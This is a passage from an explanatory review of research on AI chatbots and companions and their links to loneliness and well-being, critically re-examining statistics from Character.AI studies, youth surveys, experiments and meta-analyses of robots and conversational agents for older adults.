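Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with six statements, which people rated from 1 to 7. Only one, "I feel lonely", was directly about loneliness. The others covered life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, belonging and support. The main results are therefore about general well-being, and loneliness makes up a sixth of the score.

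People who were more engaged at first were not significantly worse off a year later, once the researchers took into account their earlier well-being and their current engagement. The negative link ran through continued use. For intensity, it is the product of two coefficients, one from early to later intensity (0.42) and one from later intensity to later well-being (−0.08):

0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03.

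The results for companionship and self-disclosure were similar, at about −0.02 each, though the companionship result was significant only when measured by people's own descriptions, not their ratings. Well-being a year earlier predicted current well-being far more strongly than Character.AI use did, with a coefficient of 0.75.

The second step compares engagement and well-being measured in the same survey. A person who became unhappy in the months before that survey may have turned to Character.AI for comfort, and it would then look as if the chatbot had lowered their well-being. Adjusting for well-being a year earlier does not solve this, because the unhappiness started later.

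The researchers tested how much the timing mattered by replacing later engagement with simulated mixtures of earlier and later engagement. The link with well-being stayed negative, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier survey. Recent use may matter most, but we would also expect this pattern if unhappy people were turning to chatbots.

### Displacement

Chatbots might lower well-being by displacing human contact. A chatbot's constant availability may matter as much as the time people spend using it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who get used to a partner that is always there and requires nothing of them may begin to find human relationships too much work.

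They tested displacement by asking people how much time a day they had spent with others in person over the past week. People who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others (β = −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (β = 0.14). Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that could run through in-person contact:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

This effect is very small. The published scores imply that well-being had a standard deviation of around 1.4 points, so someone who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively would score about 0.03 points lower through reduced contact. That is equivalent to one in five such people lowering one of their six answers by one step.

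The three kinds of engagement gave almost the same result:

| Engagement at follow-up | Link with time in person | Link between time in person and well-being | Product | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.024 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.021 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.023 | −0.05 |

According to the abstract, lower in-person contact "mainly" explained the links between engagement and well-being, but the numbers don't support this. For intensity, contact accounts for 0.024 of a total of about 0.084, or 29%, and the share is similar for the other two. The researchers may have written "mainly" because the remaining links were no longer statistically significant, but for intensity the remaining link (−0.06) is still larger than the part explained by contact (−0.02). Among the 331 people still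 using chatbots, the remaining link for intensity was −0.11 and clearly significant. If these links reflect real effects, most of the harm would have to come from something other than lost time with people.

The order of events is also unknown, because the calculation takes chatbot use, contact and well-being from the same survey. The researchers did not ask about in-person time a year earlier, so they can't tell whether anyone's contact with people fell. The same pattern would appear if people already had few friends when they discovered Character.AI, or if depression made them both avoid people and talk to chatbots.

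People were already talking less before modern chatbots existed. Pfeifer found the decline in spoken words in recordings made between 2005 and 2019, according to the Association for Psychological Science, so someone who has few conversations in 2026 may simply be part of this older trend.

The best reason to think chatbots may displace human contact is still the randomized trial by Zhao and colleagues. People who gave up AI in that trial reported more frequent in-person contact, though most of them had used it for practical tasks.

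If displacement does occur, studies of chatbot users won't measure all of the harm. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns to a chatbot instead of family or friends, those people lose company too. A husband who spends his evenings on Character.AI may be content while his wife becomes lonelier, and a survey of users would not include her.

But chatbots can also encourage people to talk to each other. In an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, also described by the Association for Psychological Science, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Whether a chatbot replaces human contact may therefore depend a good deal on what people talk to it about.

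### The 63% who did not come back

Of the 1,182 people in the first Character.AI survey, 743 did not complete the second, mostly because the researchers could not reach them. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, where they had been recruited. Of the around 480 who remained, 439, or more than nine in ten, took part again.

People leave Prolific for many reasons unrelated to chatbots, but those who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start, had lower well-being, and were more often single than those who didn't. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use. The heaviest users, about whom there is most concern, are therefore underrepresented.

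Comparing the averages from the two surveys would also be misleading, because the first survey included hundreds of happier people who did not take the second. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second.

Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction to reduce this bias. They first estimated each person's chance of returning from what they knew about that person at the start. For everyone who did return, they then calculated the inverse Mills ratio, which is higher the less likely the person was to come back, and included it in their models of well-being and in-person time. The idea is that someone who returns despite a low estimated chance probably has some unrecorded reason for doing so, such as an unusually quiet life, and the ratio serves as a rough stand-in for that reason.

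The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection with the outcome. The main candidate here is the number of tasks people had previously completed on Prolific. Regular users of the site were much more likely to return, and there is no obvious reason why their experience there should change how chatbots affect them. But people who have completed thousands of online surveys may spend more time alone at home, and those who returned despite a low chance of doing so did report more time with others. The correction may therefore reflect this difference in lifestyle as well as the effect of drop-out, so it reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

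### A helpful and a harmful path among Chinese students

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026), a shorter study, found evidence of benefit as well as harm. Hu surveyed students at four Chinese colleges three times during one semester, about eight weeks apart. All had used a chatbot such as DeepSeek or Doubao in the three months before the first survey, and 1,200 answered all three surveys.

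Hu asked students mainly how supported they felt while using chatbots, rather than how much they used them. The survey included statements such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for." Students who felt more supported in the second survey were less lonely in the third (β = −0.166). On the eight-question version of the UCLA loneliness scale, which runs from 8 to 32, students who reported one standard deviation more support scored 0.92 points lower. The same link was not significant between the first and second surveys.

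The harmful path ran through social anxiety, meaning fear and discomfort around other people. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were more socially anxious eight weeks later (β = 0.161), and more anxious students were lonelier eight weeks after that (β = 0.232). The product is

0.161 × 0.232 ≈ 0.04,

or about a quarter of the size of the helpful link.

A chatbot might comfort a student after an awkward lunch and also make it easier for her to skip the next one, so that she gets less practice with people. But Hu did not measure how often students met others, and the anxiety may well have come first, since a student who dreads conversation has good reason to like a chatbot that won't judge her.

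Hu may have found a benefit that the year-long studies did not because Hu measured how supported students felt by a chatbot, while those studies measured chatbot use. Students who feel cared for by a chatbot are the ones it is helping. Those who tried one in a bad week and found it useless would count as frequent users in Folk and Dunn's surveys but score low on Hu's measure.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. Hu tried to compare each student with their own average, but the random-intercept model did not produce a stable solution, so lasting traits such as shyness could explain both paths. The study recruited whole classes but did not record which class each student was in, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Some published figures are also hard to reconcile. The average depression score was nearly the same in the second and third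 surveys (12.39 and 12.45), with a similar spread, yet the share of students above the screening threshold rose from 55% to 73%.

If the results hold up, they are discouraging for people who have nobody else. The link between feeling supported by a chatbot and lower loneliness was strong among students who had plenty of support from family and friends (β = −0.287) and practically absent among those who had little (β = −0.023). Students with little support did not become lonelier, although Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among Character.AI users in a similar position. A student might use a chatbot to work out how to tell friends about a problem, but a student without friends has nobody to tell afterwards.

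## Surveys and chat records of people who use AI companions

Stanford HAI's account of lower well-being among poorly connected Character.AI users comes from an earlier study by the team behind the 12-month follow-up. Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon surveyed 1,131 users once and published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. A preprint was titled *The Rise of AI Companions*, which is also the title of an unrelated Elon University report.

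The survey and the follow-up are probably not independent evidence, because the team most likely recruited largely the same people for both. The entry requirements were the same, and average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the survey and in the first round of the follow-up.

### Three ways to identify companionship

The researchers recruited native English speakers in the United States through Prolific. Of the 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its chatbots, and 1,131 of these completed the survey for $4. They could earn another $20 by installing a browser extension and donating their chat history, after removing anything they wanted to keep private. There were 244 donors in the preprint and 237 in the published version. The preprint's donors contributed 4,363 conversations, averaging 95 messages each.

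The team identified companionship use in three ways:

- People chose their main reason for using the chatbots. Only 12% chose companionship over entertainment, productivity or curiosity.
- People described their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords, which GPT-4o then classified. By this measure, 51% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner".
- One language model summarised each donated conversation, and another classified the summary. Of the donors, 93% had at least one companionship conversation.

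The large differences make sense because someone who mainly wants entertainment may still call a favourite character a friend, and a donor with dozens of adventure stories is counted in the 93% if they had even one heart-to-heart conversation.

Another widely repeated figure is probably wrong. According to Stanford HAI, more than 80% of the donated chat sessions revolved around emotional and social support. The preprint also describes the figure as a share of sessions, but it almost certainly refers to people. All six percentages it gives for conversation topics match a whole number of people out of 244. For emotional support, the calculation is

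196 / 244 = 80.33%,

which is the published figure. Four in five donors therefore seem to have had at least one such conversation, but support may have made up much less than 80% of their chats.

It is also hard to tell when a Character.AI user is being sincere. One published example of emotional support is a user asking a "wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict, which sounds more like part of a fantasy story than a request for help with a real problem. Human annotators agreed with 93% of the model's classifications, but they had the same difficulty judging sincerity.

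### What −0.47 means

People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had lower well-being, with a coefficient of −0.47. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents the figure as a correlation on a scale from −1 to 1, which would make the relationship strong.

In a regression comparing people of the same age, gender and relationship status who had used the platform for equally long and equally intensively, those who came mainly for companionship scored 0.47 points lower on well-being. As in the follow-up, well-being is the average of six answers on a scale from 1 to 7, so the difference is equivalent to answering about three of the six statements one step less favourably.

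The corresponding correlation is much weaker. The published item scores imply that well-being had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the gap is 0.47 / 1.3 ≈ 0.36 standard deviations. To turn a gap between two groups into a correlation, we multiply it by a factor that depends on the size of the groups. With 11.8% of people in one group and 88.2% in the other, this gives

0.36 × √(0.118 × 0.882) ≈ 0.12,

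or −0.12 with its sign. A correlation of −0.47 would mean that companionship use accounted for 22% of the variation in well-being, whereas −0.12 corresponds to about 1%. The correlation is so low partly because few people chose companionship as their main reason. The gap itself is noticeable, and about as large as the human partner's advantage over Sam in the British Columbia experiment.

The other two measures also linked companionship with lower well-being. People who described a chatbot as a companion scored 0.32 points lower than those who didn't, and donors with a larger share of companionship conversations tended to score lower (β = −0.27).

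### Heavy use and confiding

More intensive users had higher well-being (β = 0.26), which is some evidence against the idea that chatbots are harmful in themselves. In the follow-up, more intensive use was associated with slightly lower well-being after adjustment for earlier well-being.

The positive link may partly reflect how people answer questionnaires. Most of the intensity score comes from statements such as "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots", and agreeing with any of them raises the score. Agreeing with four of the six well-being statements also raises the well-being score. Someone who tends to agree with everything will therefore score higher on both. Some people may also not have answered carefully. Asked how chatbots had improved their own life, one participant wrote that "some users employ chatbots as virtual assistants", which reads as if it came from a chatbot.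 Among people who donated their chats, the positive link disappeared.

The preprint has a section titled "The more intense the companionship use, the lower the well-being". The numbers show something a little different. For people with other main reasons, each additional unit of intensity went with 0.29 points more well-being. For those who came for companionship, the model adds −0.30 to this:

0.29 − 0.30 = −0.01.

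Companionship users reported about the same well-being however intensively they used the chatbots. The other users scored higher with heavier use, so the gap between the two groups was wider among heavy users.

The results for self-disclosure are more worrying. Overall, there was no clear link between how easy people found it to open up to a chatbot and their well-being (β = 0.07). Among those who came for companionship, people who found it easier to open up tended to have lower well-being (β = 0.07 − 0.38 = −0.31). But this finding is based on only about 130 people, and the coefficient was close to zero when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions instead.

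Confiding might leave people feeling worse if a chatbot responds badly or takes the place of a friend who could have helped. It is at least as plausible that people in distress have more to confide. Some of the donated chats were about grief, abuse or suicidal thoughts, and people with such troubles are unlikely to report high well-being, whoever they talk to.

### People with few confidants

The researchers also asked how many relatives and how many friends people felt able to talk to about private matters. People with fewer confidants did not use chatbots more intensively, but they were more likely to use them mainly for companionship, and they opened up more easily. This explains part of the gap in well-being. When the researchers replaced intensity with the number of confidants in their model, the gap between companionship users and others fell to 0.22 points. Some of that drop may come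 from removing intensity, which was also linked to well-being.

Companionship use went with lower well-being, but the gap wasn't significantly larger for people with few confidants on any of the three measures of companionship. According to the preprint's abstract, the link holds particularly among people who lack human support, yet the difference is described as negligible later in the preprint.

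Stanford HAI reports that intense use among people with small networks went with poor well-being. The coefficients are 0.24 for intensity, 0.51 for the size of the network, and −0.11 for the combination of the two. From these we can calculate how far people would be from average well-being if they were one unit, or roughly one standard deviation, above or below average on each:

| | Few confidants | Many confidants |
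|---|---|---|
| Light chatbot use | −0.86 | +0.38 |
| Heavy chatbot use | −0.16 | +0.64 |

Heavy users with few confidants had below-average well-being, but light users with few confidants were considerably worse off. Low well-being was associated with having few confidants. Heavier use was associated with higher well-being in both columns, and the difference was larger among people with few confidants. This is nearly the opposite of what the headlines suggested, but it doesn't prove that chatbots helped these people, since the concerns about questionnaire answers apply here too.

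Having many confidants made less difference among heavy users, mainly because heavy users with few confidants were doing better than light users with few confidants. The preprint instead interprets the −0.11 as a sign that intense use undermines the benefits of a large network.

Users described both good and bad effects of chatbots on their lives, but the researchers asked everyone about both, so the answers don't show how common each effect is. One person wrote that chatbots eased their loneliness and made it easier to get through the day, even without a real connection. Another wrote, "I do not talk to my husband anymore". A third sometimes turned to a chatbot when feeling low, then remembered that it was fictitious and felt lonelier. These accounts at least make it plausible that the same app helps some people and harms others, which an average over 1,131 users would hide.

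### One survey, three explanations

*AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, Stanford University's summary of the study, says that poorly connected users "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The researchers surveyed people only once, so they couldn't know how lonely anyone had been before seeking that support.

A Gallup study released in November 2026 has the same limitation. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) puts the number of respondents at more than 16,000, while *Исследование* (Век, 2026), a Russian news report, gives it as 15,925. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look up information. Those who used AI as a friend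 reported more loneliness.

Suppose that companion users in such a survey average 6 on the three-question UCLA scale, and everyone else averages 5. Here are three ways this could have come about:

| What happened | Users before they had a chatbot | Users in the survey | Others in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots made people lonelier | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Lonelier people chose chatbots, which had no effect | 6 | 6 | 5 |
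| Lonelier people chose chatbots, which helped | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The researchers see only the last two columns, which are the same in every row. Taking the chatbots away might make users less lonely if the first row is true, but it would make them lonelier if the third is true.

Surveying a million people would let the researchers measure the one-point gap very precisely, but they still wouldn't know which row applied. They could ask people how lonely they were before they started using a chatbot, but someone who has grown fond of one may remember that time as lonelier than it was.

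A third factor could also produce the gap. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) describes an international study that linked young people's well-being more strongly to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. A girl who dreads going home, for example, may be lonely for that reason, and may talk to a chatbot because she trusts no adult.

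Gault quotes Gallup's researchers as saying the findings cannot show whether young people turn to AI because they are lonely, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether other circumstances explain the link.

### How many young people have a companion?

The 33% is higher than most estimates for adults, but it covers anyone who has used AI as a companion, which may include teenagers who tried it once. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar share from a separate survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most respondents with an AI companion said they could open up to it more easily than to certain friends or family members.

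Few of these young people seem to be replacing all human company with AI. In Gallup's survey, around 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must have had such a friendship too. Even if everyone without one used an AI companion, they would make up only 7 of every 33 users, or about a fifth.

In most countries, young people were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. But almost half of the Australians with an AI friend considered the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Some of this difference may come from how people in each country use rating scales and what they expect of a chatbot.

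Such ratings are a poor measure of loneliness because people can find something helpful in the moment without being less lonely overall, as happened with the chatbot in British Columbia. In the same survey, six in ten respondents often or always scrolled through online content when they were lonely, and those who did found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. Yet young people with strong in-person friendships were lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference.

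### Better mood, weaker ties

The research in *Psychology & Marketing* that made news in September 2026 found signs of both benefit and harm. Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria began with public comments about Replika on Reddit, YouTube and Trustpilot. Petrova reports that some users said their stress had almost vanished, while others had little time or desire left for their friends. People who post about an app tend to have strong feelings about it, so the comments show that these effects can occur but not how common they are.

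The team then ran two experiments. In the first, 167 university students read a scenario about talking to a chatbot that was either warm and understanding or somewhat robotic. Those who read about the warm chatbot reported better psychological well-being (mood, self-esteem and a sense of purpose) but worse social well-being (face-to-face relationships and involvement in a community). How close students felt to the chatbot seemed to account for both results.

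The second experiment, with 350 students, presented each of the two kinds of chatbot through either text or augmented reality. Students in the augmented-reality groups watched a video and imagined the chatbot sitting next to them in their room. Augmented reality strengthened both effects of the warm chatbot.

Because the students read different scenarios, the researchers could compare a warm chatbot with a cold one, which surveys of existing users can't do. But none of the students talked to a chatbot. Their real friendships couldn't deteriorate while they read a page of text, so their answers must reflect how they imagined their social lives would change or how they felt about them at that moment. Such predictions can be wrong. In De Freitas's 2023 experiment, people expected to feel considerably lonelier after a chat than they did.

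The experiments suggest that the warmth that makes a chatbot comforting could also make other people seem less necessary, but they don't establish the headline's claim that chatbots damage offline relationships. A test of that claim would have to give people warm and cold chatbots for several weeks and count how often they saw their friends.

### Belonging and self-esteem

A second paper in *Psychology & Marketing*, announced in November 2026, is more favourable. Varqa Shamsi Bahar of Durham University and colleagues in Cardiff and Manchester studied why some companions seem to make their users less lonely and others don't. The press release, ResponseSource's *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem*, describes one qualitative and four quantitative studies with 1,447 participants, 868 in the United Kingdom and 579 in the United States.

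Their answer is "synthetic mindfulness", a user's perception that a companion is attentive, non-judgmental and responsive. People who saw their companion this way felt more accepted and connected, and thought better of themselves. Both were associated with less loneliness. This resembles De Freitas's explanation that companions help by making people feel heard.

The press release also makes the stronger claim that such companions "reduced loneliness". The studies looked at how people used their companions and experienced the conversations, and an association between these experiences and loneliness has the same three explanations as the Gallup result. Someone with high self-esteem and plenty of friends may be more inclined to see a chatbot as attentive. As in Hu's study of Chinese students, the people who feel well supported by a chatbot are also the ones it helps.

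Bahar thinks AI companions may be particularly useful for loneliness caused by a life change, such as moving. The students in British Columbia were in that situation, yet Sam did no more for their loneliness than a journal did. Bahar and his colleagues also warn that some users may come to prefer AI companions to people, and he recommends using the companions only temporarily.

### Sorting users into profiles

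These averages may hide different kinds of users. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, looked for such groups among 467 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom who talked to AI for social purposes, using data from an earlier online survey by Banks. Participants spent an average of about five and a half hours a week with their companion, and three quarters named a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT rather than a dedicated companion app.

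The researchers used latent profile analysis, which treats the sample as a mixture of hidden groups. It estimates the average answers in each group and how likely each person is to belong to it. Researchers try different numbers of groups and choose one that describes the data well without adding groups that contribute little.

Here the groups were based on five things:

- how far people used the AI for practical purposes
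- whether they found the exchange enriching
- how much they felt in tune with it
- whether they thought it could have experiences such as joy or fear
- how much they felt it had become part of themselves

Users fell into five profiles, ranging from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it. Practical use and companionship tended to go together, so someone who relied on an AI for work could also be close to it. People could feel very close to an AI without believing it had a mind.

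How well people's need for closeness and care was met differed strongly between profiles, rising steadily with intimacy. Loneliness differed only weakly. The first result partly reflects the method, because the researchers sorted people by how close they felt to the AI and then asked about a need for closeness. The weak link with loneliness is more informative, because if a close bond with an AI greatly reduced loneliness, we might expect the most attached users to be clearly less lonely. But they might have been lonelier to begin with, in which case the weak link could hide a real benefit.

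The five profiles also lie along a single line from distant to close, and Sahandi and Banks describe them as graded positions on a continuum. The method can divide a gradual range into groups even if there are no distinct types of people.

An earlier classification by Liu and colleagues separates how much people use chatbots from how they are doing. It has seven groups, including "Lonely Light", "Lonely Moderate", "Well-Adjusted Moderate" and "Fulfilled Dependent" users. Loneliness helped define these groups, so we can't treat it as a result of belonging to one. But the groups show that two people can both use a companion moderately and differ greatly in how lonely they are, and that some people who depend on one seem content. The hours someone spends with a chatbot are therefore a poor guide to whether they need help, and asking whether they have anyone else to talk to would be more useful.

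## Older and isolated people: what pooled trials show

Comparing a chatbot with a person may not be relevant for people who have nobody else to talk to. *Digital Companionship* (2025), an interview study, describes a 40-year-old Replika user whose chronic disability makes it hard for her to leave home. She has become anxious and withdrawn, and Replika gives her a stability and reassurance that she struggles to find with people. The finding that first-year students did better texting a classmate wouldn't help her much, because if her realistic alternative is an evening alone, the chatbot only has to be better than no company.

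To test whether a chatbot is better than nothing for isolated people, researchers would have to give chatbots to some of them and compare their loneliness with that of similar people who get nothing. The closest evidence comes from studies of older adults, many of whom live alone. Most of these studies are tiny, so researchers combine their results in meta-analyses.

### How pooling works

Studies measure loneliness on different scales, so the researcher first converts each result into standard deviations. She then takes an average that gives more weight to the more precise studies. The usual weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error. Here are three invented trials:

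| People in the trial | Fall in loneliness relative to the control group | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 25 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 |

The pooled effect is

(6.25 × 0.60 + 25 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.10) / 131.25 ≈ 0.16,

while a plain average of the three would be 0.33.

This calculation assumes that the true effect is the same in every trial, which is unlikely when one trial tests a robot in a Japanese care home and another tests a smart speaker in an American flat. Researchers therefore mostly use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary. It adds the variance of the true effects to each trial's squared standard error before calculating the weights. If the true effects in the example have a standard deviation of 0.2, the weights become 5, 12.5 and 20, and the pooled effect rises to 0.23.

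The smallest trial now has 13% of the total weight instead of 5%. This is reasonable if effects really vary between trials, but small trials with disappointing results are the most likely to go unpublished, so giving more weight to the small trials that were published can make the pooled effect too large. Pooling also can't remove a bias that all the trials share.

### Robots, voice assistants and very few modern chatbots

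Sha, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of relational agents for loneliness across age groups*, pooled 14 studies and found that loneliness fell by 0.55 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.88). That is a moderate effect, and much larger than those in the recent trials of ChatGPT. But the 14 studies had only 286 participants in total, fewer than the British Columbia experiment alone, and the smallest had four. The researchers also warned of a high risk of bias. They stopped searching for studies in September 2022, ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their result is now mainly of historical interest. They expected language models to make such programs more effective, but had no data to test this.

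A later review by Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, covers 17 studies of older adults without dementia. The participants were 78 on average. Nine studies used robots, four used voice assistants, two used animated characters on a screen, and two used chatbots. Besides conversation, the devices offered riddles, reminders, singing, exercise and sometimes video calls. Half of the studies gave a device to 18 people or fewer.

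Loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52) across the ten studies the researchers could pool. If the three-question UCLA scale has a standard deviation of 2 points, as assumed earlier, this is about 0.7 points, equivalent to seven in ten people lowering one answer by one step. Robots seemed to reduce loneliness more than other devices did (0.48 against 0.27 standard deviations), but the robot figure comes from four studies and has a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.94, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

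A larger problem is that all ten results compare people with themselves before they had the device. Satake and colleagues had planned to compare users with control groups, but too few studies had one.

People who are unusually lonely when a study begins tend to become less lonely without any help, and this alone could produce a sizeable drop. If researchers recruit people who are one standard deviation lonelier than average, and loneliness scores taken a few months apart have a correlation of 0.7, the group's expected score at the end is only 0.7 standard deviations above average even if the device does nothing. That is a fall of 0.3 standard deviations, nearly the whole pooled effect. The real bias is probably smaller, because many of the studies recruited people for living alone rather than for being lonely, but without control groups nobody can tell how much smaller.

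The review also can't show whether the devices affected social isolation, because none of the 17 studies measured it with a validated scale. A device would have counted as a success if it made an older woman feel better, even if her neighbours visited less often.

Only one of the 17 studies used a large language model, and it was left out of the pooled result because its report lacked the necessary averages. The pooled result of 0.35, which comes from ten studies, therefore covers only robots, smart speakers and older chatbots. Valerie Jones was involved in all three studies that used the Amazon Echo. One of her participants, Richard, used his Echo to call his niece.

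Two further meta-analyses have the same or a similar gap. *Wired for companionship* (2026) pools 19 studies of social robots with 1,083 older adults and reports a significant drop in loneliness. Residents of care homes and other institutions benefited more than people living independently. One possible reason is that a robot in a shared lounge gives residents something to talk about with each other, which it can't do for someone who lives alone. If so, the result is weak evidence that a robot would help someone who can't leave home. Newer studies did not find larger effects than older ones, though 19 studies are too few to reliably detect a moderate improvement.

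*Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness* (Meier, 2026) included only randomized trials with a control group, and seven trials with 580 participants qualified. The technology could be an app, an online course, video calls or a robot, so this is not an analysis of chatbots. Loneliness fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control groups, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.59 to a rise of 0.17.

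A single trial with 580 people would have given an interval less than half as wide. The interval is so wide because there were few trials and they disagreed. Meier estimates that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.28, which also makes it hard to predict what the next programme would do. A rough prediction combines this variation with the standard error of the pooled effect, about 0.16, and multiplies the result by 2.6 because there are only seven trials:

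0.21 ± 2.6 × √(0.28² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.21 ± 0.84.

Meier's more elaborate method gives a similar range, from a fall in loneliness of 1.14 to a rise of 0.63, so a new programme might help a great deal, do nothing or make people considerably lonelier.

The smaller trials also tended to report larger benefits. This can happen when unsuccessful small trials go unpublished. A second check found no sign of missing trials, but neither check is reliable with only seven trials. Meier left out another eight studies because their reports lacked the statistics he needed, and he decided not to contact the researchers. He left out more studies for this reason than he included, so the average could have been quite different with them.

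### Why the averages can't be ranked

There are many other ways to reduce loneliness, including therapy, social skills training and group activities. *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *American Psychologist*, pools 280 studies of all kinds of programmes. The table shows its results beside the others, with positive numbers meaning that loneliness fell:

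| Meta-analysis | Programmes | Studies | Compared with | Fall in loneliness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | Relational agents | 14 | Varied | 0.55 | 0.23 to 0.88 |
| Satake and colleagues | Conversational agents, older adults | 10 | The same people before | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.52 |
| Meier | Technology of any kind | 7 | Control groups | 0.21 | −0.17 to 0.59 |
| *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* | All kinds | 122 | Control groups | 0.50 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
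| The same | All kinds | 118 | The same people before | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.46 |

Conversational agents averaged 0.35 in studies without a control group, practically the same as the 0.38 average in the 118 studies of ordinary programmes that also had none. This comparison is fairer than one with the 0.50 for ordinary programmes, which is measured relative to a control group.

Results from controlled trials can't simply be ranked either, because they depend on what the control group did. If one trial compared a visiting scheme with a waiting list and another compared a chatbot with a weekly phone call, the visiting scheme would probably look better even if the people visited and the chatbot users improved equally.

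Surprisingly, the average effect was larger in controlled trials than in studies without a control group. People on waiting lists may become lonelier, perhaps from disappointment, which would make the programmes look more effective than they are. *Wired for companionship* reports the same pattern for robots. The two kinds of study may also have tested different programmes on different people.

Bergsträsser, Schmahl and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, reviewed 79 studies of people over 60 and judged the programmes too different to pool. They had the impression that activities without technology, particularly group meetings and educational or psychological programmes, tended to do better than technological ones, and that combinations of the two also looked promising. This agrees with the British Columbia result, but it is a judgement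 across separate studies, most of which did not compare the two kinds of programme.

The reviewers rated all 24 randomized trials in their review as having a high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. This is almost unavoidable, since people can tell whether they have been given a robot. The *American Psychologist* analysis likewise rates confidence in its estimates as low or very low, so its estimate of 0.50 is not a firm benchmark either. More usefully for isolated people, it found that the benefits were about as large one to six months after a programme ended and did not differ significantly by age.

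These averages don't show whether a modern chatbot helps isolated people more than doing nothing. A language model can hold a far better conversation than a smart speaker that tells jokes, so it might relieve loneliness more. It can also take on new roles. Yi-Chieh Lee of the National University of Singapore found that older adults felt less lonely when they helped an AI companion with its tasks, according to the university's *Can AI help improve care for older adults?* (2025).

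But better conversation doesn't guarantee less loneliness over time. The French participants enjoyed talking with modern assistants, yet they ended the month lonelier. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a July 2026 review, calls the evidence that companion chatbots produce lasting reductions in loneliness "promising but still emerging".

### Older adults in Guangzhou

In spring 2026, Lifeng Chen, Xiucai Yang and Hong Chang surveyed 427 people aged 60 to 89 in Guangzhou, southern China, for *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. In the previous three months, 168 had used an AI such as Doubao, DeepSeek or Kimi for company or reassurance, or to share everyday experiences or express emotions. The others had used AI only for practical tasks or not at all.

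The companionship users were less lonely. Among people with an average number of human ties, the gap was 1.2 points on the three-question UCLA scale, after adjustment for age, education, income, health, living alone, confidence with apps and several other things. The gap was larger among people with fewer ties, as measured by the Lubben scale, which runs from 0 to 30:

| Human ties | Lubben score | How much less lonely AI users were |
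|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 12 | 1.6 points |
| Median | 16 | 1.1 points |
| Upper quartile | 20 | 0.7 points |

The gap shrinks by 0.587 points for every five points on the Lubben scale, so in this model it would disappear at a score of about 26.

We would expect this if chatbots helped most the people who had the least company. It would also partly appear if well-connected people started out less lonely, since their scores would have less room to fall.

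Occasional chats with Doubao are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 1.2 points. Loneliness in the sample had a standard deviation of 1.67 points, so the gap is about 0.7 standard deviations. That is twice the pooled effect of the devices and seven times the effect of giving up AI for two weeks.

The users probably differed from the non-users in ways the researchers didn't measure. A woman of 75 who tries a chatbot may be more curious and active than her neighbour, or have a grandson who installs the app and asks how she is finding it. The Lubben scale would count the grandson but not measure how attentive he is. The users may also have been less lonely before they started, which a single survey can't show.

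The sample probably also lacked the people most relevant to the "better than nothing" argument. The researchers recruited at community health centres and local activities, which housebound people rarely attend, and only 16% of participants lived alone.

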